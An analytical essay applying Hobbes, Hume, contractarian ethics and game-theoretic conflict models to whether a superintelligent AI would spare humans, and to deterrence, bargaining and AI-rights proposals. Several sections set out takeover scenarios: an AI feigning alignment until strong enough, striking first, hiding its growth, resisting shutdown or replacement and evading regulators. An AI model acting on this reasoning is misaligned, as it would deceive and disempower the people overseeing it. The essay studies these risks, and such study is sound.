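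The duty comes from trust. People give a ruler power for the sake of their safety, and he would betray that trust if he used it for something else. In *De Cive*, Hobbes appealed to this trust when discussing rulers whom people had chosen, but with conquerors he appealed only to the conquerors' own interests. An AI that took power without anyone's consent would be like the conquerors. If people willingly gave an AI power, Hobbes could say that it had a duty to keep them safe.

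Even then, the people could not hold it to that duty. Hobbes said that a ruler answers only to God for how he treats his people. Subjects make their covenant with one another and not with the ruler, so he has no covenant with them to break. Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* that a ruler can act wickedly without doing his subjects any injustice. His example was King David, who had Uriah killed because he wanted Uriah's wife. According to Hobbes, David wronged God but not Uriah. Answering to God might seriously restrain a believer, but it would restrain a Hobbesian reasoner only if that reasoner expected God to punish it.

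Hobbes came closest to discussing a strong group that wants a weaker group's land in a remark about colonies. He thought that a state with too many poor people should send them to thinly populated countries. The settlers were not to exterminate the people they found there, but they could force them to live closer together and feed themselves from smaller plots. He did not explain why the settlers should stop short of extermination, or say that they would owe the inhabitants anything for the land. He wrote that when the whole world became too full, the last remedy would be war.

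### Dominion without a contract

Hobbes thought that irresistible power gives a ruler a natural right of *dominion*, meaning a right to rule that does not come from any contract. Under such a ruler, only the weak are in danger, and the ruler does not have to give up anything. This relation differs from a war between equals, where both sides are in danger and Hobbes thought neither could end the war by winning, and from a peace by agreement, where both sides give up some of their liberty.

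Hobbes had only God and an imaginary man in mind, so we have to extrapolate to judge whether a superintelligence could have such dominion over humanity. His standard of irresistible power would exclude many AI systems far stronger than any person or country. If everyone together could stop an AI by cutting off its electricity, it would not meet that standard. Such an AI would be more like a conqueror, with some reason to offer people their lives and some freedom in return for reliable work.

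If an AI did meet the standard, Hobbes's argument would imply that it had no reason to make a covenant with humans to keep itself safe, and so would owe them nothing under one. Hobbes did write that an irresistible man could have ruled and defended everyone else, but he did not explain why such a man would want to defend them, and an indifferent AI might have no reason to.

Hobbes wrote that God has no ends, because to desire something is to lack it. A being that lacks nothing has no need to take anything from people. We would not have the same reassurance about an AI. An AI that wanted to prove as many theorems as possible, for example, would always lack some theorems, and it could use people's land and energy to look for more.

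Even an irresistible power rules only if it has some use for obedience. Hobbes said that God is king only of those who believe in him and understand his commands, and that his power over stones and animals is not really a kingdom. By the same reasoning, an AI that took what it wanted without giving people orders would not be ruling them. Its relation to them would be more like a farmer's relation to wild animals. Hobbes thought that people may tame useful animals and destroy dangerous ones.

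The weak would keep some liberties. Hobbes held that no one can make a binding promise not to defend himself against death. He also said that when a group is plainly too weak to defend itself, each member may run away or surrender as he thinks best, like a few soldiers facing a whole army. People would therefore do no wrong by resisting an irresistible AI or by making separate deals with it, though such deals would make united resistance harder to organise.

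People might try to get a promise from the AI before it became too strong, for example that it would always let them switch it off. But Hobbes wrote in *De Cive* that if a monarch keeps his power to rule but promises something that would weaken it, the promise is void. He argued that a ruler who means to go on ruling cannot have meant to give away what ruling requires. By that reasoning, an AI that already ruled could not bind itself to leave people the switch. They would be safe only while they actually controlled the switch and it still worked.

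## Whether those who cannot bargain are owed anything

If people could no longer switch off a superintelligence and had no other leverage over it, Hobbes's argument would give it no reason to make an agreement with them. The Scottish philosopher David Hume discussed a very similar case in 1751. He thought the strong would still owe the weak something, though he would not call it justice.

### Hume's weaker creatures

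Hume, in *Of Justice*, imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans but so much weaker in body and mind that they could never resist, or make people "feel the effects of their resentment", whatever people did to them. Hume held that the laws of humanity would require people to treat these creatures gently, but that justice would not restrain people in dealing with them. The creatures could own nothing, since they would have to hand over at once whatever anyone wanted, and human kindness would be their only protection.

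Hume used "justice" narrowly, chiefly for the rules about property and promises. He thought these rules bind people only because they are useful, and he tried to show this by imagining circumstances in which they would be useless. Nobody claims to own the air, because there is plenty for everyone. Survivors of a shipwreck may take whatever will keep them alive, whoever owned it before. An honest man who falls among ruffians may pick up the nearest sword, no matter whose it is.

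His reasoning about the weaker creatures goes roughly as follows.

1. The rules of justice bind people only where keeping them is useful to society.
2. Among equals they are useful, because people who rob one another provoke resentment and suffer for it.
3. The weaker creatures cannot make anyone suffer for robbing them.
4. So people would gain nothing by respecting the creatures' property.
5. So the rules of justice do not bind people in their dealings with the creatures.

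Hume's argument starts from what is useful to society but ends up counting only what is useful to the strong. Rules against robbery would be extremely useful to the creatures, but Hume does not count this benefit because he thinks that a society requires some degree of equality, so people and the creatures would not form one. The creatures' weakness therefore places them outside society, and their interests do not count. Anyone who thinks that a benefit matters whoever receives it can reject the argument at this step.

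With an AI as the stronger species and humans as the weaker creatures, Hume's conclusion would apply only if humans were completely helpless. If they could shut down a power station that the AI relied on, they could make it feel the effects of their resentment, and rules of justice would have some use. Being able to work would not be enough. Hume's creatures, who live in "servile obedience", could presumably dig and carry for their masters, but this gives them no claim to wages because people could take their labour by force.

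Humans would also be worse off than Hume's creatures in one respect. Hume traced moral duties to feelings such as sympathy, which most people have, so the creatures could hope for gentle masters. An indifferent AI has no such feelings. Hume thought that blame comes from the feelings of observers, so on his account people would still be right to call the AI cruel, but this would not protect them.

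Hume knew that the strong are tempted to underestimate others' strength. He wrote that Europeans had imagined themselves in the position of a stronger species towards native Americans, and had thrown off justice and even humanity in dealing with them. Sugden (2019), in *Hume’s theory of justice and Vanderschraaf’s Vulnerablity Objection*, finds it hard to say how Hume would have shown that the Europeans were unjust as well as inhumane. One answer that fits Hume's theory is that the native peoples could fight back, so the Europeans had misjudged their own position.

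Hume's other example is women. He thought men acting together had enough force to keep women in slavery, but that women could usually break up the men's alliance by charm and persuasion. Humans might similarly hope to divide a group of AIs, if they had something to offer some of its members.

### The objection from exclusion

Many philosophers think Hume's conclusion discredits any theory that leads to it. The political philosopher Brian Barry argued that people ordinarily think justice matters most where power is very unequal, so a theory in which justice lapses under those conditions can hardly be a theory of justice. A slave, for example, needs protection from his owner far more than one rich merchant needs protection from another.

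Martha Nussbaum argued in *Frontiers of Justice* (2006) that later contract theories, by assuming rough equality as Hume did, leave out people with severe disabilities, people in poor countries and animals. She started instead from what a being needs to live with dignity. On that approach, an AI's duties to humans would depend on what humans need, whether or not they could do anything in return.

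Allen Buchanan raised a subtler problem. Someone's ability to contribute depends partly on how other people have organised the work. A man who cannot read may be a good farmhand but have nothing to offer once every job involves paperwork. Schmidtz (2012), in *The Limits of Reciprocity*, quotes Buchanan's complaint that under a theory of justice as reciprocity, we cannot even ask whether the choice of framework was just. An AI might build factories that ran too fast and too hot for people to work in. Humans would then contribute nothing, but only because of the AI's decision. People make similar decisions today when they choose which jobs to automate.

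Vanderschraaf (2011), in *Justice as mutual advantage and the vulnerable*, calls the general complaint the "Vulnerability Objection". In later work that Sugden discusses, Vanderschraaf defines the vulnerable as people who cannot by their own efforts add to what cooperation produces. They include infants, old people with dementia and people with severe disabilities from birth. Vanderschraaf accepts that a theory giving these people nothing is not a proper account of justice.

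A Hobbesian could reply that the critics are only reporting their feelings about helpless people, but he would then have to say that nobody owes a newborn baby anything for its own sake, since a baby has no more bargaining power than Hume's creatures.

### Replies to the objection

"Justice as mutual advantage" is the view that justice is a set of rules that everyone gains by following. Its defenders can accept that it excludes the helpless, as the modern contractarians David Gauthier and Jan Narveson do. This is consistent, but it makes "owes nothing" a weaker claim than it sounds. If owing someone restraint just means standing to gain from a bargain with him, then saying that an AI owes humans nothing only means that it would gain nothing by bargaining with them.

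Vanderschraaf tries instead to show that rules of mutual advantage can protect people who contribute nothing. He adapts a game Sugden devised to model a custom in some British working-class communities before the welfare state. When one worker fell ill, the others took up a collection for him.

In each period of the game, one member of the group falls ill at random, and the others decide whether to contribute. The giver loses much less by contributing than the sick member gains. Everyone begins in good standing, and the rule is to contribute whenever the sick member is in good standing. A member who breaks the rule loses good standing and gets no help until making a contribution that the rule requires. Vanderschraaf adds some members who fall ill as often as the rest but can never contribute. In Sugden's simplified version, they always count as being in good standing.

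Suppose the group has ten members, two of whom can never contribute. Each contribution takes 1 from the giver and is worth 3 to the recipient. In each period, a working member has a one-in-ten chance of falling ill and receiving help worth 21 from the seven other workers, and a nine-in-ten chance of staying well and giving up 1. On average he gains 2.1 − 0.9 = 1.2 per period. If he refuses to help a vulnerable member, he saves 1 now, but he may fall ill before he has regained his standing. Refusing leaves him worse off on average as long as there is at least a 46% chance that the game will continue for another period. So even a purely selfish worker would help people who can never help him, because the other workers would punish him if he didn't.

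The rule works only if there are not too many vulnerable people. If six of the ten could never contribute, the other four would gain nothing on average from taking part.

Sugden agrees that such a rule can sustain itself, but denies that the relationship between the workers and the vulnerable is mutually advantageous. Two people who can help each other have a reason to agree to do so, but that reason does not extend to someone who can never help. The figures above support him, since each of the eight workers would gain 1.4 per period instead of 1.2 if they helped only one another. Selfish workers would therefore obey the inclusive rule if they already had it, but they would not choose it.

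Sugden suggests that people adopt the inclusive rule for other reasons. People can easily move from thinking that everyone who is well should contribute to thinking that they should contribute *if they can*. They may also think it inhumane to exclude someone from the scheme for a disability that is not their fault.

*Three vulnerability objections to justice as mutual advantage* distinguishes the objection that such a theory *cannot* protect the vulnerable from the objection that it does not *guarantee* their protection. A single example, like Vanderschraaf's game, is enough to answer the first objection but not the second. Many critics would accept only a guarantee, because they think justice requires concern for the vulnerable in all circumstances.

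Humans can take only a little hope from the game. Nobody could punish a single AI with no equals for neglecting humans. Several AIs might punish one another for this, if they sometimes needed one another's help and already had a custom of looking after humans. People could try to establish such a custom while AIs still depended on them. But selfish AIs would all gain by later agreeing to drop it, just as the eight workers would gain by agreeing to help only one another.

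A better reply is that mutual advantage explains only one part of morality. John Rawls treated society as a system of cooperation and set severe disabilities aside. In a passage Sugden quotes, he wrote that we should not expect any account of justice "to cover all cases of right and wrong". Schmidtz puts reciprocity at the core of a just society, but holds that no single principle is more than one element of justice.

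Sugden reads Hume in this way too. Hume thought that a father has a duty to care for his children and a rich man has a duty to help the destitute, though neither is a duty of justice. These duties need not be weaker than duties of justice. The law in Hume's Britain required every parish to support its destitute inhabitants from local property taxes. According to Sugden, Hume distinguished the two kinds of duty by the feelings behind them. Sympathy directly moves people to feed a starving child, but they approve of repaying a debt to a rich man only because they see the value of the general rule.

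If this is right, an agent can owe others restraint without benefiting from it. Even completely helpless humans could have a moral claim on an AI, though the AI might ignore it.

### Reasons, wrongs and predictions

Discussions of powerful AI often run together three claims about an AI over which humans have no leverage.

- It would have no self-interested reason to spare humans.
- It would do no wrong by harming them.
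- It would in fact harm them.

Harming someone may still be wrong when the agent has no self-interested reason to avoid it. A nurse alone at night with a dying patient who has no relatives may have no self-interested reason to leave his watch on the table, but taking it would still be theft. The argument that the AI would do no wrong must also assume that Hobbesian contractarianism is the whole of morality. Hobbes himself did not hold this view, since he thought a ruler could act wickedly without doing his subjects an injustice.

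An AI might also do no wrong because, like a flood that drowns people, it was not the kind of thing that can do wrong. This reason would have nothing to do with its power. Whoever built or released it would be to blame, and the harm would be just as bad for the victims.

Predicting that an AI would harm people requires different premises. An agent can lack a reason to spare someone without having a reason to hurt him. A hiker has no self-interested reason to spare the ants beside a path, but he doesn't leave the path to step on them. A builder who wants to put a house there will destroy the nest, even if he doesn't dislike ants. To predict that an AI would act like the builder, one has to assume that it has a goal it can achieve more easily by harming people, that it doesn't care enough about them to hold back, and that no rule it follows forbids the harm.

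Mohseni cites Barnett's argument that an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. This is partly right, because an AI that nobody can threaten has no need to strike first. But it could still harm people to get their land and electricity.

Even if an AI would do great wrong by harming people, it might harm them anyway, so proving that humans have moral claims would not make them safe.

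### From moral philosophy to AI

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, an early paper that applied this problem to AI, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three ways greater intelligence might improve an AI's behaviour. The AI might find kindness useful, acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argued that none of these was likely to be enough unless people deliberately designed the AI to be benevolent.

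Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, reports a talk in which Fox made the Hobbesian part of the argument explicit. Fox distinguished "instrumental" benevolence, which serves some other goal, from "axiomatic" benevolence. The instrumental kind, he said, results from other people's ability to monitor, punish and reward, and people might be unable to do these things to a superintelligence. If an AI could hide what it was doing, people might not know when to punish it, even if they were able to.

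LessWrong's *Benevolence*, a 2012 wiki entry that Fox and others edited, states the claim more broadly. It holds that benevolence is useful to an AI only when humans have roughly equal power, and that an AI much more intelligent than humans will not care about the rewards and punishments they can deliver. But intelligence alone would not make an AI indifferent to losing its electricity. The conclusion follows only if humans can deliver no reward or punishment large enough to matter, and the entry gives no argument for that.

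The entry gives a stronger argument against the hope that an AI might grow into kindness. Some people begin by helping others for their own advantage and end up caring about them. But a very capable AI would probably avoid such a change, because an agent that gives up its present goals is less likely to achieve them. An AI that wanted to prove theorems would expect to prove fewer of them if it came to care about people. The same reasoning is reassuring if the AI already cares about people, since it would then try to keep caring about them.

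A capacity for moral judgement might not help either. In *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, Dung defends the "orthogonality thesis", the view that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. He predicts that a superintelligence with goals bad for humanity would usually keep them, however well it could judge right and wrong. He rejects an objection that relies on objective moral facts and on the claim that nobody can sincerely judge an action wrong without feeling some motivation to avoid it. He also gives tentative reasons to think the thesis would apply to a superintelligence built with methods close to today's, especially reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. If he is right, an AI could know that it was wronging people and continue to do so.

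More recent writers have stated the extra premises more clearly. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that negotiation works when neither side can be sure of winning a conflict. It says people could strike a deal with an AI that was useful to them and too weak to overpower them, but predicts that the deal would last only until the AI was strong enough to take over. The paper bases this prediction on the AI's motives as well as on human weakness. It argues that the AI would want to preserve itself, because staying in existence helps with almost any goal, and that it might eliminate people to make sure they could never switch it off. It also notes that humans are driving many species to extinction without intending to.

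*Against Coercion* (2026) argues that a superintelligence would take over mainly because humans can turn it off. It proposes that the law make deleting an AI a crime and let AIs own the computers they need and their weights, the numbers that store what they have learned. The AIs would remain loyal partly because the law would also protect them from one another. The scheme relies on the AIs' self-interest, so it does not depend on whether they owe humans anything. It would do little to restrain an AI that wanted more computers than the law allowed and had nothing to fear from humans or other AIs.

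Mohseni quotes two defenders of legal rights for AI, the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein, who argue that rights to hold property and make contracts would allow repeated, profitable trade between humans and AIs. They concede that their argument does not cover the most capable systems, which might need nothing from humans and risk nothing by attacking them.

### Care that does not depend on bargaining

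An AI might spare humans because it cared about them. Parents feed a baby because they care about it, not because they fear it or want its labour. Mohseni reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton argues that an AI will replace people unless it cares for them as a mother cares for her baby. Another computer scientist, Stuart Russell, has proposed building machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences and which are uncertain what those preferences are. Such a machine would let people correct it, because it would learn something about their preferences from the correction. Neither proposal requires humans to have any bargaining power once the machine exists.

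A little care might not be enough, however. In Mohseni's model, an AI gives a weight *α* to human welfare and 1 − *α* to its own goal. Suppose it needs nothing from people and can divide all resources as it likes. Let *s* be how productive resources are in human hands compared with the time before AI, and *κ* how much of its own goal the AI achieves per unit of resources. Mohseni's formulas then imply that the AI will choose to leave people better off than they were before AI only if

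*α* > *eκ* / (*s* + *eκ*),

where *e* is about 2.718. If *s* is 10, people need a tenth of all resources to be as well off as before. An AI with *κ* = 10 would leave them more than that only if it gave their welfare a weight above 73%. With *κ* = 100 the weight would have to be above 96%, and with *κ* = 1,000 above 99.6%. As the AI gets better at using resources for its own goal, each unit it leaves to people costs it more.

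Mohseni warns that particular values of *α* mean little, because they depend on the units used to measure the two payoffs. The upward trend also depends on Mohseni's assumption about the AI's goals, namely that the AI's gain from an extra unit of resources grows without limit compared with the human gain. If resources became more productive for people as fast as for the AI, *κ*/*s* and the required weight would stay the same.

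The model also treats care as something the AI trades off against its other goal, but care can instead set a fixed limit. A decent builder does not reconsider whether to kill the neighbours whenever land prices rise. Similarly, if an AI treated a certain minimum for humans as fixed, its growing ability to use their resources would give it no reason to go below that minimum.

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Byrnes (2026) looks for motives of this sort in human psychology. He asks what would happen if developers gave versions of two human drives to a hypothetical AI that learns somewhat as a human brain does. The first is sympathy, which makes people feel good when their friends feel good. Byrnes thinks sympathy alone would be dangerous in a powerful AI, because the most efficient way to maximise pleasure might be to strap everyone to tables and give them heroin.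 The AI might also feel sympathy for the wrong things, such as teddy bears, or care as little about humans as most humans do about bacteria.

The second drive is a desire for approval, which in people develops into pride in being honest or helpful. Byrnes considers arguments on both sides of whether this pride would survive an extreme imbalance of power. On the pessimistic side, he notices that when he is tempted to lie, he imagines someone catching him. A superintelligence could think of lies that nobody would detect, so nothing might stop it from lying. If it wanted admiration, it could brainwash people into admiring it.

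On the optimistic side, he worries about someone catching him in a lie even when the other person would not mind, yet he is happy to annoy people by disagreeing with them in public if he is sure he is right. So he dislikes being dishonest, and experiences that dislike as a fear of getting caught. People also try to live up to the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, and nobody can brainwash a cartoon character into liking them. By contrast, an AI that behaved well only because it feared getting caught would wait to misbehave until it had a very good plan.

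Byrnes concludes that some motives of this kind can survive an extreme imbalance of power but do not arise automatically. He leaves unresolved the pessimistic argument that people tend to go wrong when they have unchecked power or no company, so even sincere pride may need other people to keep it in check. Much of his evidence for the optimistic view comes from examining his own motives, and he has spent his life among people who could catch him misbehaving.

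## Conflict models and the power to deter

An AI that did not care about people might still leave them alone because attacking them was too dangerous. Economists and political scientists have modelled when the threat of harm keeps a stronger party peaceful, and a few writers have applied these models to AI.

### The deterrence sum

Let *G* be what an attacker would gain, *p* the chance that the victims manage to retaliate, and *L* what the attacker would lose if they did. Attack pays when

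*G* > *p* × *L*.

Hobbes's weakest man deters the strongest because *L* is so large. Suppose a strong man values his neighbour's field at 5 and his own life (*L*) at 1,000. If taking the field carries a 1% chance of being killed, his expected loss is 10, so he is better off leaving it alone. But this risk protects only things worth less than 10 to him, so he would still take a field worth 20.

Having copies reduces *L*, and speed reduces *p*. If an AI ran twenty copies and lost 50 rather than 1,000 when someone destroyed one of them, its expected loss would be only 0.5. If it also thought fast enough to stop nine plots in ten, its expected loss would fall to 0.05, a hundredth of the field's value.

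People could deter the AI better by acting together. If robbing one person led a thousand others to attack, each with the same 0.1% chance of destroying a copy, the AI would expect to lose one copy, worth ten times the field. Such a confederacy, as Hobbes called it, would deter an AI that wanted only one field. An AI that wanted all thousand fields would gain 5,000 and still expect to lose only one copy, worth 50.

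For the power to destroy an AI to deter it, the AI must also believe that people would leave it running as long as it behaved. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that companies own their AI systems and have strong reason to replace one whose goals differ from theirs. An AI that expects people to switch it off anyway has little more to lose by rebelling, so threats of punishment do little to deter it.

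### Economies run by force

Piccione and Rubinstein (2007), in *Equilibrium in the Jungle*, studied an economy in which robbery carries no risk. Everyone has a known rank in strength, and a stronger agent can take anything from a weaker one without losing anything. Agents cannot form alliances. The economy is in equilibrium when no agent can take something it wants from a weaker one.

In the simplest case, the strongest agent takes whatever he likes best, the next strongest chooses from what remains, and so on down the ranking. If there are three agents and ten loaves, and the two strongest can eat four each, the weakest gets two. Piccione and Rubinstein proved that the result is efficient in the economist's sense, meaning nobody could be better off without someone else being worse off. An efficient result can still leave the weakest agent with nothing, as it would if the strongest could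 eat all ten loaves.

So the weak get something only because the strong have limited appetites. Piccione and Rubinstein defend this assumption for consumption, since a person can physically consume only so much, but they accept that the desire for wealth may have no limit. An AI that wanted to prove theorems could likewise always use more resources.

The weak may not be safe even if the strongest agent's wants are limited. In his closing comments, Piccione notes that there may be several ways to produce everything this agent wants, and that it has no reason to choose the one that leaves the most for others. An AI with modest needs might get its electricity by covering a desert with solar panels or by flooding an inhabited valley. If both were equally easy, it would have no reason to prefer the desert.

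The jungle model leaves out secret plots and alliances, the two ways Hobbes says the weak can kill the strong. Piccione and Razin's model comes closer to Hobbes's alliances by giving power to coalitions, so that agents determine the social order by choosing whom to join. The original jungle therefore describes what happens among self-interested agents when Hobbes's premise of rough equality is false, and it does not refute him.

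In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, Gans (2018) added an AI to the jungle model whose only goal is to make paperclips, an example from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. If the AI is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, it takes everything in the only equilibrium.

Gans then supposed that the AI starts with no power and has to spend resources to acquire it. It will climb to the top of the ranking if, at every step, the property it can newly seize is worth more than the resources it spends on that step. It must also get its first resources from the weakest people for nothing, perhaps by persuasion, because it has nothing to spend at the start.

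He found one reason why such an AI might stay weak. He assumed that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other, specialised AIs, and so can gain power only by switching on one whose goal is to accumulate power. This new AI would be stronger than the paperclip AI and could take all its resources. The paperclip AI would have the same problem controlling the new AI that people have controlling AI, so it would leave the new AI switched off. It would still use AIs that only do research, since they would be too weak to take its resources. It would have to get resources by voluntary trade, and people would be no worse off for its existence.

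Gans's argument is ingenious, but it requires the stronger AI to be a separate agent with different goals. He doubts that the paperclip AI could build a helper that handed over whatever it seized, because a helper that was never quite sure it had finished would go on gathering power. But he leaves open whether an AI could improve itself while keeping its original goals, and he accepts that the danger would return if it could. An AI might also gain a good deal of power by running more copies of itself, which would presumably have the same goals. The argument also does not apply to an AI that people have already made stronger than themselves.

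### Why the weak may fight harder

In the jungle model, a slight advantage in strength is as good as an enormous one. Real contests are often less one-sided. Hirshleifer (1991), in *The Paradox of Power*, observed that poorer or smaller contenders often improve their position relative to richer ones, because they have reason to commit a larger share of their resources to the conflict.

Heley (2022), in notes that share Hirshleifer's title, sets out the model. Each side divides its resources between production and fighting. What they produce goes into a common total, and their fighting efforts, *F*₁ and *F*₂, decide how they divide it. In the usual contest formula, side 1 gets the share

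*F*₁ᵐ / (*F*₁ᵐ + *F*₂ᵐ),

where *m* measures how decisive the conflict is. If *m* is 1, a side that fights twice as hard gets twice as much as its opponent. If *m* is 4, it gets sixteen times as much.

Suppose an AI has 99 units of resources and humans have 1, each unit put into production yields one unit of output, and *m* is 1. The humans do best to put their whole unit into fighting, and the AI's best reply is to put 9 into fighting and 90 into production. The AI keeps 90% of the output, or 81, and the humans get 9, although they could have produced only 1 by themselves. If the AI doubled its fighting effort to 18, its share would rise only to about 95% and output would fall to 81, leaving it with about 77.

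The paradox disappears when conflict is decisive enough. If *m* is 4, the AI keeps more than 99% of the output by putting only about 3.3 units into fighting, and the humans end up with about 0.8. Better weapons have the same effect. If *m* is still 1 but each unit of the AI's fighting effort counts a hundred times as much as a human unit, the humans get slightly less than 1. A superintelligence would probably have both advantages.

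Successful harassment of this kind could also endanger the weak. In the first example, the AI lost 18 units per round because of the humans, since it kept 81 and could have produced 99 in peace. If it could get rid of them for good by spending 50 units, it would recover that amount within three rounds. Hirshleifer's formula divides the output of a continuing conflict, so it does not include this option.

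### The bargaining range

War destroys things that both sides want, so both would usually prefer some division of resources to fighting. The set of such divisions is the *bargaining range*. In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon made the existence of this range the starting point of an influential theory of war.

In Salib and Goldstein's example, a war between humans and AIs would destroy 20% of all resources, and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each side therefore expects 40% from war. Both would do better under any agreement that gives each more than 40%, so humans could get anything between 40% and 60%.

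Now suppose the AI would win 99% of the time and war would destroy only 1% of resources. From fighting, the AI expects 99% of the remaining 99%, or 98.01%, and humans expect 0.99%. There is still a narrow bargaining range. Humans can get at most 1.99%, because the AI would rather fight than accept less than 98.01%. By the formula Mohseni uses for human welfare, resources would have to become about fifty times as productive for people to live as well on 1.99% as they did before AI.

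Humans might not get even that much. The range shows which agreements the AI would accept, but a skilled negotiator would offer only a little more than the other side's minimum. That minimum is 0.99% here, and it could be lower, because people facing a 99% chance of destruction would probably settle for very little.

The two sides are also more likely to miss a narrow range of acceptable deals. Salib and Goldstein note that wars often begin because the two sides disagree about who would win. In the first example, the agreement would fail if each side thought it had a 70% chance of winning, since each would then demand at least 56%. In the second, a much smaller mistake would prevent agreement. If humans thought their chance was 3% when the AI correctly put it at 1%, they would demand at least 2.97% and the AI would offer at most 1.99%.

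Chang and Luo (2017), in *Endogenous Destruction in Conflict*, show that fighting can be the rational choice when reaching a settlement under the threat of war itself uses up resources. If an AI had to spend 3% of all resources guarding against human treachery, and a war would destroy only 1%, it would lose less by fighting. Ordinary states are seldom in this position because their wars are so destructive, but an AI with precise weapons might be.

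### Promises that the future breaks

Even a good agreement may fail if one side is growing stronger, because that side will later be able, and have reason, to break it. The political scientist Robert Powell described war as this kind of commitment problem.

The two examples above can describe the same parties a year apart. This year the odds are even and war would destroy 20% of resources. Next year the AI would win 99% of the time and war would destroy 1%. Let all present and future resources be worth 100, of which 5 arrive this year. If humans fight now, they expect 40. If they wait, they get at most this year's 5 plus 1.99% of the remaining 95, a total of about 6.9. Both sides would do better than fighting now if the AI promised humans 45% forever and kept its promise, but it would gain by breaking the promise next year, so the humans should attack now.

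The AI can work this out too, which gives it a reason to strike first or to hide how fast it is growing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* argues that an AI weaker than humans would rationally fake agreement with their goals until it was strong enough to pursue its own. The AI can also face time pressure. If it knows that its developers are about to replace it with a newer version, it may act even though its plan will probably fail, because waiting would be worse.

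An agreement could last if something kept the AI from gaining a decisive advantage, or if humans kept some means of punishing a breach. A promise alone would not bind a Hobbesian reasoner, even one that made it sincerely when the two sides were equally powerful.

### Rights as a way out

Salib and Goldstein have proposed the most detailed scheme for making peace worthwhile to both sides. They begin with a game in which humans and an AI each choose whether to attack or ignore the other. Humans can attack by shutting the AI down, retraining it or forcing it to work entirely for them. Whichever side attacked would try to make the effects permanent, because the other might recover and strike back.

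| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI ignores | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If the other attacks, attacking brings 1,000 instead of 0. If the other is peaceful, attacking brings 5,000 instead of 3,000. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have had 3,000 in peace. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Salib and Goldstein say only the order of the payoffs matters, and acknowledge that other games might fit the situation. If attacking a peaceful opponent brought only 2,900, for example, neither side would want to be the first to break the peace.

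In Salib and Goldstein's model, giving AIs a right not to be deleted can work if it shifts enough value to the AI, but the arrangement is fragile. Humans would exploit the AI and get 3,500, and the AI would obey and get 1,500, which is more than the 1,000 it would get by fighting. If a one-sided attack yielded 3,999 instead of 5,000, no such transfer could work, because the AI would need at least 1,000 to obey and humans would need at least 3,000 to prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. Humans would also always be tempted to revoke the right, since every benefit to the AI would come at their expense.

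Salib and Goldstein instead want AIs to have the rights to make contracts, own property and sue people who damage them, as companies do. An AI could sell people a vaccine in return for computing time. Courts can enforce small contracts, and both sides gain from each one. No court could enforce a promise between the two sides not to destroy each other, though, because a breach might destroy the courts too.

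In the model, each honoured contract is worth 3 to each party, so 1,667 of them bring in more than the 5,000 from a successful attack. Once both sides expect to trade for that long, neither wants to attack first. But mutual attack is still an equilibrium, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking too. Salib and Goldstein therefore want to grant the rights early, while AIs are still weak, as a sacrifice that signals humans intend to cooperate.

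The calculation is too favourable to peace because it leaves out discounting, which Salib and Goldstein say would generally only increase the number of contracts needed. But if the discount factor (the value of a payoff next period relative to the same payoff now) is 0.99 from one contract to the next, even an endless series of contracts is worth only 300, so no number of them can add up to 5,000. The factor would have to be above 0.9994. That may be realistic if the parties make many contracts a day, but it is a further assumption.

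A more serious problem is that trade continues forever in the model while the spoils of war stay at 5,000. A victorious AI could keep producing with captured land and factories. If it could earn 4 per round by itself and only 3 by trading with people, its total gains from peace would never match those from war. Peace is better for the AI in the long run only if people add something that it could not get more cheaply by replacing them. Salib and Goldstein rely on comparative advantage for this, an argument about trade that has to be justified separately from the model.

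They also cite evidence that trade reduces violence among humans. In one randomised trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks were more likely to vote for peace. But Israelis and Palestinians can seriously harm each other, so the trial cannot show whether trade would restrain a party that the other side could not harm.

### Where the scheme applies

Salib and Goldstein do not expect rights to help with every AI. They call a system *low-power* if humans can reliably control it whatever its goals, and *high-power* if it could reliably overpower humanity. *Moderate-power* systems have some chance of escaping human control, but an all-out conflict would be risky for them.

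Granting rights to a low-power system makes little difference because the system poses no great danger. Salib and Goldstein write of a high-power system, "We are dead either way." Rights can change the outcome only for systems between these extremes. They think this middle range is very wide, and that even a superintelligence might fall within it if it still gained from trade or feared losses from war.

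A moderate-power system might not stay at moderate power, especially if it could own property, because it could save its earnings and spend them on chips, research or weapons until it no longer needed peace. Salib and Goldstein would forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence, and would make them report how they used their computing power. Penalties would depend on how far a breach moved the AI towards high power, even if it had not yet hurt anyone. This is a sensible answer to Powell's problem because it tries to prevent the shift in power instead of relying on promises about what will happen afterwards. But regulators would have to detect breaches by a system that might be much better at hiding them than they were at finding them.

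### Burning the crops

A retreating army may burn its own crops so the invader cannot eat them. This *scorched-earth* strategy does not require any chance of winning, so it could remain open to people who could no longer defeat an AI.

Suppose again that the AI would win 99% of the time, but that humans could destroy 30% of all resources before they lost. The AI would expect 99% of 70%, or 69.3%, from war, so it would accept an agreement that gave humans up to 30.7%, compared with 1.99% when war destroyed only 1%. To get the same result by fighting better, humans would have to raise their chance of winning from 1% to about 30%, which is probably much harder than wrecking factories.

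The ideal target is something that the AI needs and people can do without. Salib and Goldstein suggest a "dead-hand" system, named after a Russian system designed to launch nuclear weapons even if the country's leaders were dead. Theirs would cripple the production of advanced AI chips in an emergency, and they think this loss might only modestly impede human life. Even an off-switch that worked only some of the time would reduce what the AI could expect to gain from war.

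The automatic trigger matters because an AI might doubt that people who had already lost would burn the factories, since they would gain nothing by it. For the threat to deter it, the AI would also have to know about the system in advance but be unable to disable it. These requirements are hard to meet together, because whatever the AI learned about the system would help it look for a weakness. A false alarm could also destroy the chip supply.

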